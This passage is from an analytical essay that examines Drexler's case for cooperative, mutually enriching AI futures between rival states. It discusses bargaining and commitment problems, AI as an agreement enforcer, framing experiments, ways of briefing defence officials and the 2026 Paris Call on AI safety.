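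*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey of hopeful scenarios, warns that this kind of bargaining can be efficient but unfair, because the powerful may use a head start to lock in their advantage. It also raises the question of what would stop a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives. Such a scramble is likely, as the example shows. If the weaker state could raise its disagreement outcome from 150 to 300 by arming now, it could demand more in any later negotiation, and the leader would have the same reason to stay ahead. The prospect of a generous settlement could therefore start the race that the settlement is meant to prevent.

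States sometimes fight even when a deal exists that both would prefer. In 1995 Fearon gave private information as one reason. Each side knows its own strength better than its rival does and has a motive to exaggerate it, so the two may never find terms both would accept. AI could make this worse. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory to a possible war between people and AI systems, and lists the difficulty of measuring what AI can do as a likely cause. Two governments trying to compare their AI systems would have the same trouble.

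Fearon's other main reason, which Robert Powell developed in *War as a Commitment Problem*, is that a state can't always bind itself to keep a promise. Suppose two states have equal chances of winning a war today, but one of them will have a 90 per cent chance next year. The stake is worth 100, and war would destroy a fifth of it. The declining state expects 40 from fighting now and only 8 from fighting next year. A lasting even split would give each side 50, which is more than either expects from war now. But next year the stronger state could break the agreement and offer little more than 8. If the declining state foresees this, it may attack now.

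The commitment problem gets worse the faster power shifts, and Drexler expects very fast shifts. He thinks armed forces could be transformed within years, or possibly months. Mass-produced defences would solve the problem if they were already in place, because the declining state could then survive a broken promise. The plan depends on rapid change, but until those defences exist, rapid change also makes promises harder to believe.

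### Can anyone count on winning?

Drexler's main reply is that no government can know it would win. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), he argues that a state can't be sure how AI will develop, what its rival has built or stolen, or how untried weapons would perform against an enemy that keeps adapting. One of his examples is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. He adds that becoming confident of winning would be dangerous, because a nuclear-armed rival that saw itself losing might strike first, perhaps by detonating a weapon high above the sea to disable data centres without directly killing anyone.

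This reply is stronger than it looks, because the matrix leaves out the chance that an attempt to defeat a cooperative rival fails. If failure means a contest worth 0, the attempt is the better choice only when the chance of victory is above 95 per cent. If failure means −100, the chance must be above 97.5 per cent. A government that took Drexler's uncertainties seriously could hardly be that sure of winning.

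But uncertainty restrains only governments that recognise it, and Fearon's work on private information suggests that governments often overrate their chances. It also doesn't stop a race that has already begun, because if the rival is seeking dominance, a contest that might go either way is still better than certain defeat. And a leader who believes a rival is about to pull far ahead may attack even if the danger is imaginary, a risk that Karl Mueller raises in the volume by Kreps and colleagues.

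### AI as the enforcer

A more speculative answer is to let AI enforce the deal. Inside a country, people can trust a contract with a stranger because courts will punish whoever breaks it. States have no such authority above them. Two rivals might create one by jointly training an AI system, inspecting it and giving it control of enough weapons to punish a breach. If the system could reliably follow fixed rules for as long as the agreement lasted, neither side would need to trust the other's future leaders.

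The rivals would have to trust the system instead. Inspecting an AI model's internal parameters doesn't reveal everything it will do, and one side might sabotage the joint training. The rivals may not need perfect assurance, since the deal only has to be better than war or defeat. But a permanent enforcer with its own weapons would make some of the largest decisions itself, which fits poorly with Drexler's picture, in which AI systems do limited tasks and people keep the large decisions.

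Such a settlement would also serve whoever held power when the parties made it. If the AI systems that negotiated it were personally loyal to a few leaders, those leaders could take everything from their own citizens as well as from weaker countries, then make the arrangement permanent. Drexler's standard would rule that out, but a workable enforcer could protect an unfair deal just as well as a fair one.

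The means to enforce an agreement might also arrive too late. As AI raises the stakes, the fear of losing everything without an agreement could become intolerable, and one side might go to war before enforcement is possible. To prevent this, AI would have to improve the tools for making and checking deals faster than it increased the temptation to strike, and there is little evidence so far about whether it will.

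## How to use the argument in governance discussions

An official who accepted Drexler's argument might still be unable to raise it at work. In the 2018 talk, Drexler explained this with the Overton window, the range of ideas that a community will discuss seriously at a given time. Effective altruists could discuss thousandfold growth that year, but a foreign ministry could not.

Drexler distinguishes realistic claims, which physics and engineering allow, from credible ones, which officials are ready to believe. For advanced technology, he says, the two don't overlap. If he is right, governments are planning for a future that won't happen, and officials won't take anyone who describes the likelier one seriously.

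### Plausible versions of strange claims

To avoid this problem, Drexler looks for plausible claims, which sound unfamiliar but not exotic and lead to the same policies as the realistic ones.

| What Drexler thinks realistic | A version that officials might discuss |
|---|---|
| AI services at a superintelligent level | Wide use of high-end AI |
| Production limited only by physics | Automation that scales up fast, which already worries people because of jobs |
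| Energy on the scale of the solar system (10²⁶ watts) | Very cheap solar power, with enough to spare for removing carbon from the air |
| The solar system's materials | Asteroid mining, or resources that don't limit growth in the near term |
| Complete defensive stability | Greater defensive stability |

A power supply of 10²⁶ watts would be about five trillion times what humanity uses now. An energy minister can ignore that figure and still consider how cheap solar power would affect a dispute over gas fields.

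An adviser who substitutes a weaker claim to get a hearing has to check that it still supports the policy. Cheap solar power could ease the dispute over gas, but it wouldn't bring the thousandfold growth in Drexler's example. Defence is a harder case because partial progress towards stability could leave states worse off for a while, as in the model by Bressler and colleagues.

The next step is to learn what each party worries about, in its own "conceptual and idiomatic languages". A general may ask about warning times, while a Communist Party official may ask whether the party would stay in power. Experts from rival countries would then draft compatible but not identical policies through track-two diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks in which nobody can commit a government to anything.

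The drafts would go into contingency plans, which officials can accept without believing the forecast behind them. Drexler then expects events to give "a hard shove" that discredits existing policy. By then, people in many institutions should know about the alternative and know that their counterparts elsewhere know about it too. Otherwise, each government might privately favour the alternative but assume the others would reject it.

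The range of acceptable policy debate has shifted since 2018, and heads of government now discuss advanced AI in public. But in *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler still described discussion of defensive stability as "almost invisible". Officials have hardly begun to consider defensive stability, although the Paretotopia argument depends heavily on it.

### Preparing to pivot

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, which has the subtitle "Preparing to Pivot", Drexler turned the method into a programme with three lines of work:

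- **Technical and institutional analysis** of how AI could help governments deploy defences and inspection systems quickly.
- **Political and cultural analysis** of how governments' ideas of their own interests could change.
- **Multilateral bridge-building**, which means explaining the shared gains to the analysts who influence rival governments.

He also sketches how events might unfold in four stages. First, studies of defensive systems lead to unofficial talks, which draw on lessons from US–Soviet arms control. At the tipping point, growing uncertainty makes governments reconsider, and the earlier talks shape official negotiations. During the transformation, urgency overcomes bureaucratic routine, and rivals verify each other's steps as they rearrange their forces. In the new equilibrium, great powers keep their autonomy, and their remaining conflicts no longer threaten anyone's survival.

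Drexler asks governments to plan for contingencies while keeping their current policies. He thinks proposing to reverse current trends would be unrealistic, whereas contingency planning need not provoke opposition. He also expects AI to speed up a change of course once it begins, so a government could pivot "late in the game, but before a crisis". He favours small adjustments now, because damaging a relationship does more harm if conflict is avoidable.

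The obvious danger is that governments pivot to cooperation too late, because treaties often take longer than the military changes Drexler expects. The European Coal and Steel Community was set up quickly for an international institution, yet it took about eleven months to go from a proposal in 1950 to a treaty, and more than another year to start work. If AI could change the military balance in six months, governments would need most of an agreement ready beforehand. Until they pivoted, existing policy would keep deepening distrust, and a government that pulled far ahead would have less reason to share.

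*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes cooperation as a major challenge, especially between regulators, because the potential returns tempt every powerful actor to see AI as a race. It also notes that American decisions about AI often follow party lines and can change abruptly after an election. Even a carefully prepared plan could therefore lose its support in Washington just before it was needed.

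A useful contingency plan also needs a trigger, and Drexler doesn't specify one. The period before a crisis is easy to identify only afterwards, so a government following his advice would have to choose its own triggers, such as an AI system that could design and test a missile interceptor without human engineers. The government would be wise to discuss these triggers with its rival while they still seemed hypothetical.

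### Pressure, warnings and threats

One government may see the case for cooperation before its rival does. Drexler proposes that it then use coercive cooperation, pressing the rival towards an arrangement that benefits both sides. He says the pressure has to overcome ignorance of what is feasible, institutions built around winning, and fear that the other side will cheat. Much of the pressure would come from the dangers of the arms race itself, and the rest from diplomacy. He advises against a visibly confrontational stance, since some officials in the rival government probably already see the case for cooperation.

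Drexler borrows the distinction between threats and warnings from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. A state makes a threat when it promises a punishment it might not want to carry out when the time comes. It gives a warning when it tells a rival what its own interests would require it to do anyway. A country that says it will defend its homeland is giving a warning. If it promises a nuclear strike on behalf of an ally, it is making a threat, which others may doubt because carrying it out could be disastrous.

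Drexler prefers to warn a rival that the arms race could destroy both countries. But some of that danger comes from the warning country's own weapons. If Washington told Beijing that the race was too dangerous while continuing to build weapons, Beijing could reasonably take this as a demand to let the United States win.

He also argues that if a rival understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it, this signals that the rival may be hostile. Arming faster would then be a natural response. But a rival could understand the proposal and still doubt that the defences would work, for the reasons given earlier about inspection and cheating, and outsiders could not tell this doubt from hostility.

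Drexler's plan for industry makes the signals even harder to read. He expects contractors and intelligence agencies to have larger roles in building defences, using much of what they developed for the arms race. That would help win their support at home, but a state preparing to cooperate would then buy many of the same things as a state preparing to dominate.

A rival could probably tell the difference only if the state applying pressure made a sacrifice, such as accepting inspections first or limiting the weapons the rival feared most. Drexler partly addresses this by saying that the rival should be welcome to apply similar pressure in return. He also accepts that governments will still have a full range of threats available, despite their "potentially toxic side-effects".

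A proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence, addressed mainly to France, Britain and the European Union, takes the idea much further. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced computing power in a few monitored sites, and perhaps 30 per cent of member states, acting together, could shut down a dangerous project. To press the United States and China to join, European governments would announce in advance which kinds of AI development they considered a threat to their security. They could respond first with trade restrictions, then escalate to cyberattacks and sabotage, and finally to conventional missile strikes on data centres.

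The proposal presents this as a warning, partly because cooperation would benefit the target too. By Schelling's distinction it is a threat, even if the arrangement it serves would be good for everyone, because the test is whether a state would really want to carry out the action. A French missile strike on an American data centre would be so dangerous for France that Washington might well not believe France would do it. The proposal expresses uncertainty about whether the approach would do more good than harm.

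### One briefing in two versions

Suppose a defence ministry has a new budget for AI and asks an adviser how to spend it. The adviser might write:

> Our main rival is close to overtaking us in military AI. If we fall behind, we may never catch up. The ministry should spend the whole budget on staying ahead.

This version would easily win support, at least in the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who calls it "an open secret" in Washington that mentioning China gets things done. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public's view broadly matches the White House's account of a race for dominance.

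An adviser who had read Drexler might write this instead:

> Advanced AI could make our territory easier to defend and make both us and our rival much richer. Trying to deny our rival those gains would put ours at risk, and we cannot be confident of winning. The ministry should continue its current programme and spend 5 per cent of the budget on finding out what verified defences on both sides would require.

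The adviser would then have to support several claims that the official could easily challenge.

| Claim | Likely objection | Best available answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries could become much richer while today's plans still apply | Economic forecasts show nothing like that | Even a modest chance justifies a small study |
| The rival would prefer sharing to winning | It would say so whether or not it was true | Ask what it would let us inspect |
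| Defences could protect us from an equally rich rival | Which defences, and when? | Drexler has no detailed design, so the study must look for one |
| We would discover cheating in time | A factory that makes interceptors might also make missiles | The study must estimate how fast, and the plan may fail on this point |
| We cannot be confident of winning | Then we should spend more | More spending won't tell us everything the rival has built or stolen |

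These answers are enough to justify a study but not disarmament, and "Preparing to Pivot" proposes only a study at this stage. The briefing puts defence before wealth because a defence ministry is responsible for security and may see economic growth as another department's job.

The race briefing also depends on the doubtful claims that the country can win and that winning would make it safe. Officials may not ask for evidence of either claim because existing policy already assumes both. The adviser should ask the same questions of each version.

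Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that race language is also changing how policymakers, industries and the public in the US and China see the relationship, and that it risks deepening mistrust. Public opinion in the two countries may be a further obstacle to cooperation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Chinese respondents preferred national AI regulation to international regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation.

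### Does framing change behaviour?

The best-known evidence comes from a 2004 experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, in which American students and Israeli pilots played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Some were told it was the "Community Game" and others the "Wall Street Game". *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists a sample of 48 and a cooperation rate 34.6 percentage points higher under the "Community" name. People who knew the players had expected the name to matter much less.

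Later results are mixed. Ellingsen and colleagues found 18.5 points more cooperation under the friendlier name among 448 people in 2012, and Columbus and colleagues found 10.7 points more among 204 people in 2020. But a 2015 experiment with 52 people found 8.9 points less cooperation under the "Community" name than under "Banker". Studies that compared a label with a neutral description found no significant effect, so it is unclear whether friendly names raise cooperation or unfriendly names lower it.

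The 2023 paper also reports a new experiment with 188 people. In groups of four, each player received 20 points and could put any number into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If everyone contributed everything, each player got 32 points. But each point contributed returned only 0.4 to the person who gave it, so everyone had a reason to hold back. People contributed more in the "Community Game" than in the "Wall Street Game" over ten rounds, but not in their initial decisions in a one-off game.

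*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found the reverse, with higher contributions under the "Wall Street" name. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for players' beliefs about one another. Ellingsen's team also concluded that names change beliefs about others rather than the desire to cooperate. In their experiment, the effect disappeared when players moved one after the other.

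If this explanation is right, it supports Drexler's emphasis on shared knowledge. Persuading one ministry in private would achieve little unless that ministry also came to expect its rival to cooperate. Framing might also matter less once inspectors could show each side what the other was doing.

There is less evidence about AI races specifically. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a survey experiment in which some Americans read one of three messages. One called for investment to stay ahead of China, another warned that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, and the third combined that warning with an appeal to common humanity. Only the warning on its own had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment in AI by 27 per cent. None of the messages described large gains that the two countries could share, so the experiment did not test Drexler's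 framing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game in which paired players chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how often people chose unsafe development. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so or when they were behind. This suggests that governments may need reassurance about their rivals more than another warning about the race, although in the game the risk fell only on the player who chose unsafe development, whereas a war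 would hurt both sides.

Framing can also discourage cooperation. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), AI assistants gave players personalised encouragement to contribute more to their group. When the assistants instead offered excuses for not cooperating, the effect was larger and lasted much longer. A government that keeps hearing that its rival will race anyway has such an excuse.

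Negotiation researchers study a related mistake, the fixed-pie bias, in which people assume that anything good for the other side must be bad for their own. Correcting it can reveal trades that both sides had missed. But those gains are already available, whereas Drexler wants governments to plan around wealth that nobody has produced yet.

Most of these experiments involved individuals making quick decisions for small stakes. States have intelligence agencies, domestic opponents and long histories with their rivals, and they hear many descriptions of the same rivalry. The closest test of a label for relations between states may be a 1974 experiment described in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*. Its players, who were not diplomats, cooperated more when told that the game represented "international negotiations" rather than "economic bargaining". The findings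 about beliefs may carry over to states, since governments also act on what they expect from rivals, but the size of the effects is very little help in predicting how strongly states would respond.

LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers sent about 7,300 US state legislators one of six randomly assigned versions of an email about AI, with an invitation to a webinar. Stories about AI's effects on society mattered as much as expert information. The experiment didn't test whether stories change defence policy, but it suggests that Drexler's argument needs concrete stories, which he rarely provides.

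### What Drexler leaves out

Owen Cotton-Barratt makes a similar complaint in his guide, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. He calls the approach "strategic judo", because Drexler wants to change the situation so that powerful people push towards good outcomes for their own reasons. But Cotton-Barratt still asks what actions would make a Paretotopian world more or less likely, and what technical or policy work would be most valuable. He also asks which effects of AI will come first and how the world Drexler describes might go badly wrong.

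Drexler's four-stage scenario doesn't answer these questions, so an official couldn't turn it into a work plan. He doesn't say which ministry acts first or what the first agreement covers, and he assumes that urgency will overcome bureaucratic resistance when the time comes.

Cotton-Barratt warns that Drexler's writing is abstract and dense, and that some people find his overview article a hard place to start. Other readers complain that Drexler relies on vague metaphors and never explains how anything would work. Cotton-Barratt used to hope that people could rewrite the ideas for different audiences, but now thinks readers must work them out again for themselves. If he is right, Drexler's plan to present the argument in each party's own language will be slow. A minister might read a good summary and still be unable to defend the policy when a general objected.

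### The Paris Call

Governments have recently tried a more modest agreement. The Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies supported it, but the United States and China did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies and that signatories promised shutdown mechanisms.

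In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories acknowledge shared gains, calling AI development and adoption "unprecedented drivers of economic, scientific, and social progress" and saying they want AI to be widely available. But they promise one another precautions, including outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak. The priorities in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* were also precautions: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts and accountability for developers.

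Countries can agree on precautions more easily than on how to divide future wealth, because a country can benefit from a warning about a dangerous model without bargaining over its share of that wealth. Incident alerts could also give governments some practice at structured transparency. Drexler's bargain would require much more, including defences that rivals could trust, terms for sharing the gains, and the participation of the United States and China.
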